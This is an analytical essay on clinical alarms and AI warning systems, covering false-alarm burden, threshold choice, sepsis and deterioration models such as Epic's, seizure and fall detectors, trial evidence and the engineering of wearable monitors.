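A California cancer nurse quoted in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) finds it hard to tell which alerts are accurate because so many are false. Some systems flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. In the same story, the dean of a nursing college argues that rejecting the technology would be foolish, because people miss things too. Euronews (2025) mentions calls to protect nurses from discipline if they disregard automated advice. Without such protection,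 nurses may have to answer alerts they judge from experience to be wrong, which makes each alert more of a burden.

Alarms can also save work. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) describes a unit where staff used to have to find a portable oxygen meter in an emergency. Continuous monitors ended that search, and an alarm could prompt a parent to fetch a nurse. But nurses in the unit had trouble telling real alarms from false ones. They ignored some, set the alarm limits to extreme values or turned the sound off.

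Surveys of AI use across nursing are weak evidence about alarm burden. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, reports that 32% of nurses use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and administration, with benefits for care and workflow. Nurses can use a leaflet-drafting tool when they need it, whereas an alarm interrupts their work. Time saved on paperwork might still help nurses answer alarms sooner.

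Hospitals can change the alarm burden without changing the monitor. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an Ohio hospital where a system that sends heart-monitor data directly to caregivers is replacing dozens of technicians who watch the monitors. The technicians look at a rhythm before they call a nurse, so they filter out some false alarms. If the new system filters less well, nurses will have to do that filtering themselves, but if it filters equally well, alarms may reach them sooner. The hospital expects faster, more direct care, but the article cites no measurements of either outcome.

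### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A short calculation turns the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm into a threshold. Let p be the probability that an event is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The alarm is worth sounding when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

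p > 1 / (1 + R), where R = M / F

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how the same monitor could need different thresholds in different places:

| Setting | Cost of a false alarm | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, nurse at the bedside | A glance at the patient | 99 | 1% |
| Ward, nurse down the corridor | A few minutes and an interrupted task | 19 | 5% |
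| Family at night | Broken sleep for two people | 9 | 10% |

Families will also differ in how many false alarms they accept. Parents may tolerate one every night if their child needs rescue medication, but perhaps not if the seizures always stop by themselves. A fall detector for an older person living alone can let the wearer cancel an alarm before anyone else is alerted, so most false alarms disturb only the wearer. That is one reason to set a low alarm threshold, and another is that a missed fall could leave the person on the floor for hours.

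Somebody has to set the ratio, and the people who answer the alarms know best how much of a burden a false one is. The nursing leader Brad Goettl argues that bedside nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Patients should have a say in M. A miss does less harm when nobody could have treated the event.

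The formula only works if p is a true probability in the place where the monitor runs. In the costream recordings, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.36 adds about 1.2 false alarms for each additional fall detected. For somebody who falls once a month, it adds about 2,600. A developer who chose the lower threshold because a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm would be using the right formula, but with probabilities that don't apply to that person.

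The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight. A parent loses a few minutes of sleep to the first one in a night, but may switch the device off after the fifth. In that case it may be better to set a limit, such as one false alarm a week, and choose the threshold that detects the most events within it. The limit should cover all of a person's monitors together, since three monitors that each give one false alarm a week can wake the family three times a week.

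### Silencing alarms and losing true ones

Programs that silence an existing monitor's false alarms can silence true ones too. The score used in the 2015 competition run by Clifford and colleagues counted each silenced true alarm five times, but it does not measure the total harm from errors, so a program can score higher than another even when its errors do more harm.

Ramachandran's filter shows how. Besides 65 of the 158 true alarms, it silenced 288 of the 340 false ones. The table compares it with two programs that need no model, taking one false alarm as the unit of cost:

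| Program | True alarms silenced | False alarms left | Cost, with a miss counted five times | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence nothing | 0 | 340 | 340 | 32 |
| Ramachandran's filter | 65 | 52 | 377 | 50 |
| Silence everything | 158 | 0 | 790 | 30 |

The filter gets a clearly better competition score than leaving the alarms alone, but its total cost is higher. The score is the number of correct decisions divided by the sum of correct decisions and cost, so silencing a false alarm improves it twice, by lowering the cost and by adding a correct decision. The filter silences 4.4 false alarms for each true one, so it reduces the total cost only if a miss is less than 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. However, it scores higher than doing nothing until a miss counts about 12 times as much as a false alarm.

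The formula also gives 30 points to a program that silences every alarm and 32 to one that silences none, though few hospitals would see the two as nearly equal. The competition score is useful for ranking programs on the same data, but a hospital deciding whether to install one should look at how many true alarms it silences.

A filter with these error rates, applied to the six alarm types in San Francisco, would silence about 9,500 false alarms and 580 true ones in a month. Most of the 580 might be for brief episodes that needed no treatment. But if the filter did no better on long episodes, it would also silence the alarms for about five of the 12 sustained runs of ventricular tachycardia. Counting every true alarm equally therefore penalizes a filter too much for missing harmless episodes and far too little for missing sustained runs. An evaluator should report the number of silenced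 actionable alarms separately.

There is a good argument for accepting some losses. An alarm helps only if it sounds and somebody answers it:

share of events answered = share that sound × share of those that people answer

Suppose staff answer 60% of alarms in time when most are false. If a filter loses 5% of the true alarms but staff then answer 90% of those that sound, the share of events answered rises to about 86%. This gain depends on staff responding faster when there are fewer alarms, which the studies of response times suggest but don't prove. A filter that loses 41% of true alarms, as Ramachandran's does, would lower the share to 59% even if staff answered every alarm that sounded.

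Hospitals can often remove alarms without a model to predict which ones are false. The nurse caring for the patient with 211 alarms an hour could have raised the heart-rate limit from 130 to 150 and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message. Drew and colleagues also found that only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on, and that leaving it off caused false alarms. These changes carry some risk, because a heart rate of 140, for example, would no longer sound an alarm, but staff know which alarms they have given up. A filter can also move a doubtful alarm to a quieter level instead of silencing it, so a mistake delays the response but doesn't remove the warning.

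### Seizure and fall alarms at home

Trials of NightWatch, an armband that measures heart rate and movement during sleep, give some of the best evidence on alarms outside hospital. Arends, Thijs and colleagues tested it in the Netherlands on people with epilepsy and intellectual disability (*Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in a residential care setting*, 2018). The 28 of 34 participants who completed the study had 809 major seizures over 1,826 nights. For the median participant, the armband detected 86% of major seizures, and 49% of its alarms were correct.

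One false alarm for every true one is far better than most of the hospital figures. The participants had frequent seizures, which raises precision, and the armband monitored them only at night, when people move less. The homes also had night staff whose job was to respond.

*Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy* (Van Westrhenen, Lazeron and colleagues, 2023) tested the armband in family homes, comparing two months without it to two months with it for 53 children aged 4 to 16. The children had 552 major seizures over 2,310 nights. The median sensitivity per child was 100% (range 46% to 100%).

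The median false alarm rate was 0.04 an hour, or about one every two nights. The highest rate for any child was 0.53 an hour, or about six a night. Children had to have at least one major night-time seizure a week to enter the trial, but 19 of the 53 had none during it, so all of their alarms for major seizures were false.

The parents' stress fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.1 on a 13-point scale of caregiver strain. Their sleep and quality of life did not change significantly. An alarm could help parents sleep more soundly because they no longer listen for seizures, but it could also wake them with false alarms, so these effects may have cancelled out. The trial had no comparison group, and families may have joined during a bad period that would have improved anyway, so the fall in stress is only weak evidence that the device helped.

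Wrist-worn devices can also work during the day. Beniczky, Polster and colleagues (2013), in *Detection of generalized tonic-clonic seizures by a wireless wrist accelerometer*, tested one on 73 people in epilepsy monitoring units. It detected 35 of 39 convulsive seizures, with 0.2 false alarms a day and an average delay of 55 seconds. Many families would accept one false alarm every five days. But people in a monitoring unit spend much of the day in or near bed, and somebody who cooks, cycles or plays the drums at home may set off many more. The device detects only convulsions, so a family could not rely on it for seizures without strong movement.

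The same problem is worse for fall alarms, because most people fall much less often than these children have seizures. At one false alarm every five days, someone who falls once a month would have six false alarms for each fall. That may be tolerable if the wearer can cancel them, but it would require a false alarm rate about 40 times lower than the 0.35 an hour from costream.

Sensitivity at home also depends on whether people keep wearing the device. If a detector catches 90% of falls while worn and its owner wears it 60% of the time, it catches about 54% of all falls, and fewer if the owner takes it off to bathe or to go to the toilet at night. An evaluation that counts only events during use will miss this loss and exclude people who stopped wearing the device because of false alarms. A home trial should therefore count every event from the day a person receives the device, even after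 they stop wearing it.

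## Whether a correct warning helps the patient

A monitor can give a correct warning, and a nurse can respond promptly, without the patient benefiting. Bailey and colleagues (2013) found this in *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration*, a randomised trial on eight hospital wards in St Louis. Patients who set off the alert were about five times as likely as others to need intensive care and nine times as likely to die, so the alert correctly identified high-risk patients. But sending the alerts to the nurse in charge did not change how many patients went to intensive care or died.

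### Correct warnings that change nothing

A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing often has a doctor at the bedside before the new reading reaches the model, so the alert adds nothing. Treatment may already have begun, and then the alert only interrupts the staff giving it. For some patients no treatment would change the outcome. The New York model that predicted death or hospice care within 60 days could prompt a useful conversation about a patient's wishes, which is a different benefit from preventing the death.

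Few alerts may be left once the redundant ones are removed, as an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Epic, a US company whose record system many hospitals use, released the first version of the model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on stored data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

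| Hospital stays | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The model raised an alert | 6,971 | 100% |
| The patient had sepsis | 843 | 12% |
| The patient had sepsis and staff had not given antibiotics in time | 183 | 2.6% |

About one alert in eight was correct, but only one in 38 concerned a septic patient whose treatment was late. The alerts could have helped only some of these 183 patients, because others would have recovered anyway or died despite earlier antibiotics.

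### A doctor's worry as an input

Hospital records reflect what doctors suspect as well as what they measure. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders a lactate test, takes blood cultures or starts antibiotics. A model trained on those orders can learn to predict sepsis from the doctor's suspicion.

Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 have sepsis. Another 10 septic patients are among the 900 without a test. A program that flags everyone with a lactate order would have

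sensitivity = 40 / 50 = 80%

specificity = 890 / 950 ≈ 94%

AUROC = (0.80 + 0.94) / 2 ≈ 0.87

The last formula holds because the program gives only two possible scores. An AUROC of 0.87 would look good in a paper, but the program uses no information about the patient's body and shows the doctors only what they have just done.

The leak can be less obvious than an order. Some models receive a marker for whether each value was measured or filled in, so they can learn to associate frequent testing with deterioration even when the results are normal. This is probably part of why BEACON gave low risk scores to patients without a recent lactate test. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* goes further by using the text pages that hospital staff at Vanderbilt send one another. A page asking a doctor to come and see a patient predicts deterioration well,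 but it also shows that somebody already knows about the problem.

Developers can leave such inputs out. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Prasad and colleagues that uses only data available at triage, before a doctor has ordered any tests. Leaving out test results lowers accuracy if they contain real information about the patient. Another approach is to keep the inputs but score only the predictions made before staff showed any sign of suspecting the condition.

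### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after its revision

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 in the Michigan validation. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* repeats that figure along with a sensitivity of 33%. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to show when a patient became septic.

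In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) also used Michigan records, to test how much of the remaining accuracy came from doctors' actions. When they included every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. When they kept only predictions made before clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, the AUROC fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Some fall was expected because Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, but the size of the fall suggests that the model gave staff almost no information they didn't already have.

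In 2022 Epic released version 2, which it designed to correct the earlier faults. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The study treated the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis.

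| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

Version 2's performance fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when it couldn't use the clinicians' orders, so it doesn't depend on them as version 1 did. It also did better than version 1 at every site. But the lead times cover only the patients it caught, and the researchers set the threshold to catch 60%. In Oregon, a quarter of the patients it caught had almost no lead time. The evaluation also left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of septic patients.

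False alerts remain common. At the 60% threshold, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each individual prediction within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in Massachusetts. They applied Kamran and colleagues' method to three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used in most research, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only predictions from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the start of the illness to the first culture or antibiotic, so any prediction made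 before the illness had to come before those orders.

Keeping only predictions from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, probably partly because the doctor's suspicion was no longer available as a clue. The mix of patients may also have changed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when the condition is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. That would make sense if the restricted analysis consisted mostly of patients ill enough for a doctor to order the test.

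Another result from the same study supports this explanation. Two thirds of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75, even with all the predictions included. Doctors can also easily rule out sepsis in someone with a sprained ankle, so the lower figure is a better guide to whether the model can help them.

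According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

A dispute in anaesthesia involves a similar question about easy cases. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, uses the arterial pressure wave to estimate the risk that a patient's mean blood pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg. *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis* (Hatib et al., 2018) reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions 15 minutes ahead.

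*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) argues that the samples used to test the index were poorly chosen. The positive samples came from the minutes before the pressure fell below 65, and the negative samples came from long stretches in which it stayed above 75. A pressure of 70 could therefore appear only among the positives. A rule that raised an alarm at any pressure below 75 would have had no false alarms in this test, but in an operating theatre it would raise a false alarm for every patient whose pressure stayed at 70.

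Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, replied with a new analysis of 2,022 patients. They started from every reading, whatever the pressure, and checked whether hypotension followed. The AUROC for predictions five minutes ahead was 0.92, compared with 0.96 by the original method, so the choice of samples accounts for only a small part of the AUROC. The analysis doesn't settle whether the index adds much to the pressure already on the screen, which is a strong predictor of the pressure five minutes later. Critics argue that an ordinary alarm set a few mmHg above 65 would give much the same warning.

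Trials of the index have had mixed results. In a trial of 68 patients, Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) found much less hypotension when anaesthetists used the index with a treatment plan. Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference among 214 patients, but many of the alerts led to no treatment. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025) looked at harm to patients rather than blood pressure, and found that treatment guided by the index did not significantly reduce kidney injury in more than 900 people having abdominal surgery. The index is still sold, now by Becton Dickinson, which bought Edwards's monitoring business in 2024.

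### When treatment makes a correct alarm look false

If an alarm leads to treatment and the treatment works, the predicted event never happens. An evaluator who compares alarms with events will then count the alarm as false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. A monitor flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table compares an evaluator's findings in two cases, one where nobody acted on the alarms and one where treatment prevented half of the shocks the monitor predicted.

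| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who go into shock | 100 | 60 |
| True alarms | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 120 | 160 |
| Missed shocks | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |

The monitor has prevented 40 shocks, but its sensitivity and precision have both fallen. Neither would have fallen if everyone had ignored its alarms. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the 40 patients whom treatment saved from shock will serve as examples of people who were never in danger, and the new model may stop warning about patients like them.

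Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock*, suggest that many patients who set off false alarms in their system really were in danger, and that prompt treatment prevented the shock. The system, TEW3S, recomputes the risk every hour. On stored intensive care records, it warned of 94% of shocks within the eight hours before they began, with four false alarms for every true one. Of the false alarms, 95% came within three hours of treatment with drugs to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluids or mechanical ventilation.

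That is plausible for some of the alarms, but the 95% is hard to interpret without a comparison with randomly chosen times. Intensive care patients with sepsis receive fluids or ventilation for much of their stay, so a large share of random hours would also fall close to one of these treatments. Noori and colleagues made this comparison for BEACON and found a modest difference between alarms and random times. TEW3S also fills gaps in laboratory results partly from later results, so some of its alarms may rely on data that did not yet exist.

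Nobody saw these alarms, because the test used old records. If treatment prevented the shocks, doctors had recognised the danger without help, and the alarms were correct but unnecessary. A better sign of usefulness is that TEW3S warned of 49% of shocks before doctors had started giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs together. For the other 51%, the warning came too late to prompt that treatment or didn't come at all.

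Feedback can also make a false alarm look true. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may persuade a doctor to do both for a patient who has no infection, and if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the record will show a correctly predicted case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since version 2 was already sending alerts to staff. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after its introduction. This is somewhat reassuring, but version 1 had been sending alerts before then, so the earlier rate may have been inflated in the same way.

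The Epic Deterioration Index, a more general warning score, is even more prone to this problem. According to The Hospitalist, it predicts whether a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, be transferred to intensive care or have a call made to the rapid response team, critical care staff who come to patients on the wards. If a high score automatically calls the team, the call itself makes the prediction true.

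### Benefits calculated from a replay

Some papers estimate how many lives a monitor would save before anyone has used it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU*, tested a sepsis model on the records of 1,697 children in Guangzhou. When they replayed the records, high-risk alerts came a median of 6.2 hours before doctors confirmed sepsis. The paper presents a table in which early alerts reduce mortality from 29.7% to 19.6%, with a p-value below 0.001.

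The 29.7% comes from the study itself, but the 19.6%, according to the table, comes from a 2017 paper by Seymour and colleagues on treatment times in New York emergency departments. No child in Guangzhou was treated because of an alert, so the difference between the two figures cannot measure the effect of the alerts. The p-value doesn't show whether the two groups were comparable.

The size of the reduction is also hard to justify from treatment times. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay with 4% more deaths. If that applied to these children and every one of them received treatment 6.2 hours sooner, mortality would be

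29.7% / 1.04^6.2 ≈ 23.3%

To reach 19.6%, treatment would have to start about 10.6 hours sooner for every child, but the longest lead over treatment in the paper is 10.4 hours. Even the 23.3% is optimistic, because reaching it would require the model to catch every case, staff to act on every alert immediately, and all the extra deaths associated with delay to be caused by it.

The model's predictions may also have relied on doctors' treatment decisions. Its inputs include antibiotics, steroids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and Shi and colleagues report that treatments influenced predictions more in the last two hours before diagnosis. They also acknowledge as a limitation that a retrospective study cannot evaluate how staff would respond or what would happen to patients, which contradicts the mortality table.

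### Before and after at RWJBarnabas

By contrast, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, measured deaths after staff began receiving alerts. The study, by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that adopted the Epic Deterioration Index. The system recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team when the score reaches the highest band.

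| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 18% lower. Without that adjustment, they were 24% lower, so part of the improvement came from differences between the two groups of patients.

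The comparison group is earlier patients, not patients treated at the same time without alerts, so anything else that improved care over those years would make the system look more effective. Staff may also have measured vital signs more often once the score affected care, which could have put milder cases into the high-risk group and lowered its death rate. The adjustment may not fully correct for this.

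The extra calls seem unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Calls rose by 12.2 percentage points and deaths fell by 4.5, so more than one in three extra calls would have had to save a life. Some of the fall could instead have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. The hospital group credits staff education, greater awareness and the alerts together. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

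The details of that partnership may matter more than the score. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group first adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, then sent them to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the alerts go to the team's mobile devices, so nobody has to notice a changed number on a screen. The St Louis alerts went to a nurse on the ward and had no effect on deaths. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the recipient made the difference, but the idea is reasonable to test.

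The Epic index isn't especially accurate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores on the same patients at seven Yale hospitals. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, which staff can add up by hand.

### Comparisons with patients who got no alert

A Stanford study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), has a stronger design. It covers 9,938 patients on four medical units, where a score of 65 triggered an alert and a discussion between nurse and doctor. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is nearly as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. Comparing patients just below the threshold with those just above it, a method known as regression discontinuity, therefore comes close to a randomized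 comparison.

Alerts reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate applies to patients near the alert threshold, and the effect could differ for those with much higher scores. The outcome also partly reflects staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have already discussed a patient may see less need to call the rapid response team, which would lower the count even if the patient was no better. At RWJBarnabas, rapid response calls went up, and the hospital group regarded the increase as a success.

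Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes another way to form a comparison group. The program generated alerts for 2,740 patients on four units, but staff received the alerts for only some of those patients. The two groups were similar in that the same program had flagged the patients in both. But the study wasn't randomised, so other differences in care between the groups could have affected the results.

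Comparing alerts that staff acted on quickly with alerts they didn't gives even weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the largest study of this kind, which followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used a sepsis warning system called TREWS. In that study, prompt responses were associated with lower mortality. But doctors may respond sooner when sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, and later when a patient has several problems at once. Those patients might do worse however quickly the doctor responded. Al-Juhani and colleagues rated the study's analysis at high risk of bias.

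### Fall alerts at Emory and elsewhere

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Georgia, tested an AI system for preventing falls on one unit, using sensors that measure movement with laser light. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that the unit had fewer falls and fewer injuries from falls after the sensors were installed. Emory then introduced the system at five more hospitals. VirtuSense, the developer, estimates that the system can detect 30 to 60 seconds in advance that some patients are about to get up.

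Such a warning is useful only if somebody is nearby. On the Philadelphia ward described earlier, nurses took about ten minutes or longer to respond to half of the alarms. The system partly avoids this problem with a message to the patient that help is on the way, which may persuade some people to stay in bed. Somebody still has to come, though, and a confused patient may not understand the message.

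Emory's project can't separate the effect of the sensors from the effect of changes in how staff worked with them. Emory also first installed the technology, at its Midtown hospital, as part of a "virtual nursing" programme in which remote nurses took over tasks such as admission paperwork (Emory Healthcare, 2025). Nurses on the ward may therefore have had more time for patients at risk of falling.

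A fall in the number of accidents on one unit can also be chance, particularly if the hospital chose the unit because it had been having many. *Evaluation of Sensor Technology to Detect Fall Risk and Prevent Falls* shows why a comparison unit is useful. Two medical units already had depth sensors, and one of them added sensors in the beds. The rates before the change follow from the percentages in the paper:

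| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that added bed sensors | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Comparison unit | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The paper reports a statistically significant 54% reduction in the fall rate on the first unit and a 58% increase on the second. But the two units' rates almost swapped, as one would expect if both were varying around the same average. Their combined rate dropped only from about 3.9 to 3.5. The bed sensors may have helped, but with 14 falls on one unit and 30 on the other after the change, the study is too small to tell.

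### Randomised trials

The large trial with the most favourable results tested CONCERN, a system that deliberately uses staff worry as a signal. It analyses how nurses document their work, because a nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check and write more. According to Liu's *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, CONCERN uses both the content of the entries and data about them, and shows each patient's risk as green, yellow or red.

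The trial assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or continue without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives in-hospital mortality as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were also shorter with CONCERN. Liu reports a 36% reduction in mortality, whereas the two percentages above work out to 42%.

CONCERN predicts deterioration from what a nurse already suspects, but it can still be useful because it passes that suspicion on to a doctor. A doctor responsible for many patients may not know that a nurse has checked one of them four times since midnight. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* points out that the system can register such unease before staff can say exactly what is wrong. A sepsis model such as Epic's has no comparable benefit when it repeats a doctor's suspicion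 to the same doctor. An evaluator therefore has to ask who already knew about the problem and whether that person was able to act.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports two smaller trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In the first, by Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the alert also went to a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The alert came from version 1 of Epic's model, so a model with poor accuracy can evidently still help when its alerts reach someone who can prepare the antibiotics.

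The second trial, at a hospital in Thailand, covered 574 patients with sepsis. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time to treatment fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital was already treating patients quickly, so the alert had little to improve. The model's AUROC was 0.93, so poor accuracy didn't limit the benefit.

The evidence for warning scores in general, including simple ones, is mixed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that the studies reporting lower mortality were mostly not randomised. The randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned admissions to intensive care.

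Unplanned transfers to intensive care are difficult to interpret as an outcome. In the CONCERN trial (Rossetti et al., 2025), they were about 25% more common with the system, even though fewer patients died. Some of those transfers may have saved patients' lives, yet counting every transfer as a failure would make the system look worse because of them. The main outcome should therefore be one that staff can't change simply by responding to the alarm, such as survival or days spent alive at home.

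## Engineering a monitor for live use

A monitor needs a sensor, a battery, a radio link, a program, a network and a screen or speaker to alert the person who responds. A failure in any of them can stop alerts from reaching anyone, even if the model is accurate. Suppose each of the six works 99.5% of the time and fails independently of the others. All six are then working 97% of the time (0.995^6), which leaves the patient unmonitored for about 43 minutes a day.

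### Where the model runs

| Location of the model | Energy used by the wearable | If the network fails | Privacy | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable or implant | Computation, plus radio for alarms | Detection continues, but the alarm may reach only people nearby | The raw signal can stay on the device | Hard, because an update has to reach every device |
| Phone | Constant short-range radio | Detection continues if the phone is near, charged and running the app | The signal can stay with its owner | Easy through an app store, but phone updates can cause new faults |
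| Hospital server | Constant radio; not a concern for equipment on mains power | A whole ward can lose the model's alarms | The hospital holds the data | One installation to repair in each hospital |
| Remote server | Constant radio | Losing the internet connection stops detection | Another organisation holds the data | One repair reaches everyone, and so does one mistake |

Models that read hospital records normally run on a server, as with DEPLOYR at Stanford. A wearable's model can run on the device or on a server, and the choice can involve a trade-off between privacy and ease of repair. If the raw signal never leaves a patch, no company holds it, but nobody can analyse it again after finding a software fault. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, Philips found that its remote heart-monitoring service had mishandled some recordings made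 between July 2022 and July 2024. Philips could offer doctors a new analysis because it still had the data.

Phone apps are easy to update. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes, found a bug in one Android app when only 333 people had downloaded it, and MedTech Dive reports that all of them have since updated. Releasing software to a few users first limits the damage from a mistake. But phones can fail to deliver alarms. In November 2023, according to the FDA, Philips told hospitals not to rely on iPhones or iPads for its monitoring notifications because some might not be sent.

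A simple detector on the device can keep monitoring while the link is down. *Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection* (Vittimberga, Nicolini and Scotti, 2025) describes one for very small chips. For each EEG channel, it counts sudden changes in power and adds up how far the signal moves up and down. It marks the channel as abnormal if either total is high enough, and reports a seizure when enough channels are abnormal in three consecutive windows. Its thresholds come from offline analysis of the patient's own recordings, so somebody may have to set them again if the signal changes. The tests used stored recordings and simulated hardware.

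### Energy on a heart patch

*On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* compares the energy needed to analyse a signal on a patch with the energy needed to send it elsewhere. The patch would record an ECG and heart sounds, and a small neural network would make one decision a second. The researchers measured the network's energy use on an ordinary processor and on an accelerator, a part of the chip built for neural networks. They measured Bluetooth's energy use on a separate chip.

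| Continuous task | Average power | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the accelerator | 0.086 mW | 7.4 J |
| Run the model on the ordinary processor | 0.606 mW | 52 J |
| Send 512 bytes a second | 0.31 mW | 27 J |
| Send 2,048 bytes a second | 1.145 mW | 99 J |
| Send 12,000 bytes a second | 2.64 mW | 228 J |

A typical wearable ECG produces 600 to 1,000 bytes a second, and the full ECG and sound signal in this study produces about 8,000. Analysing the signal on the patch therefore uses several times less energy than sending it, provided the patch has an accelerator. Without one, running the model uses about twice as much energy as sending the 512-byte stream.

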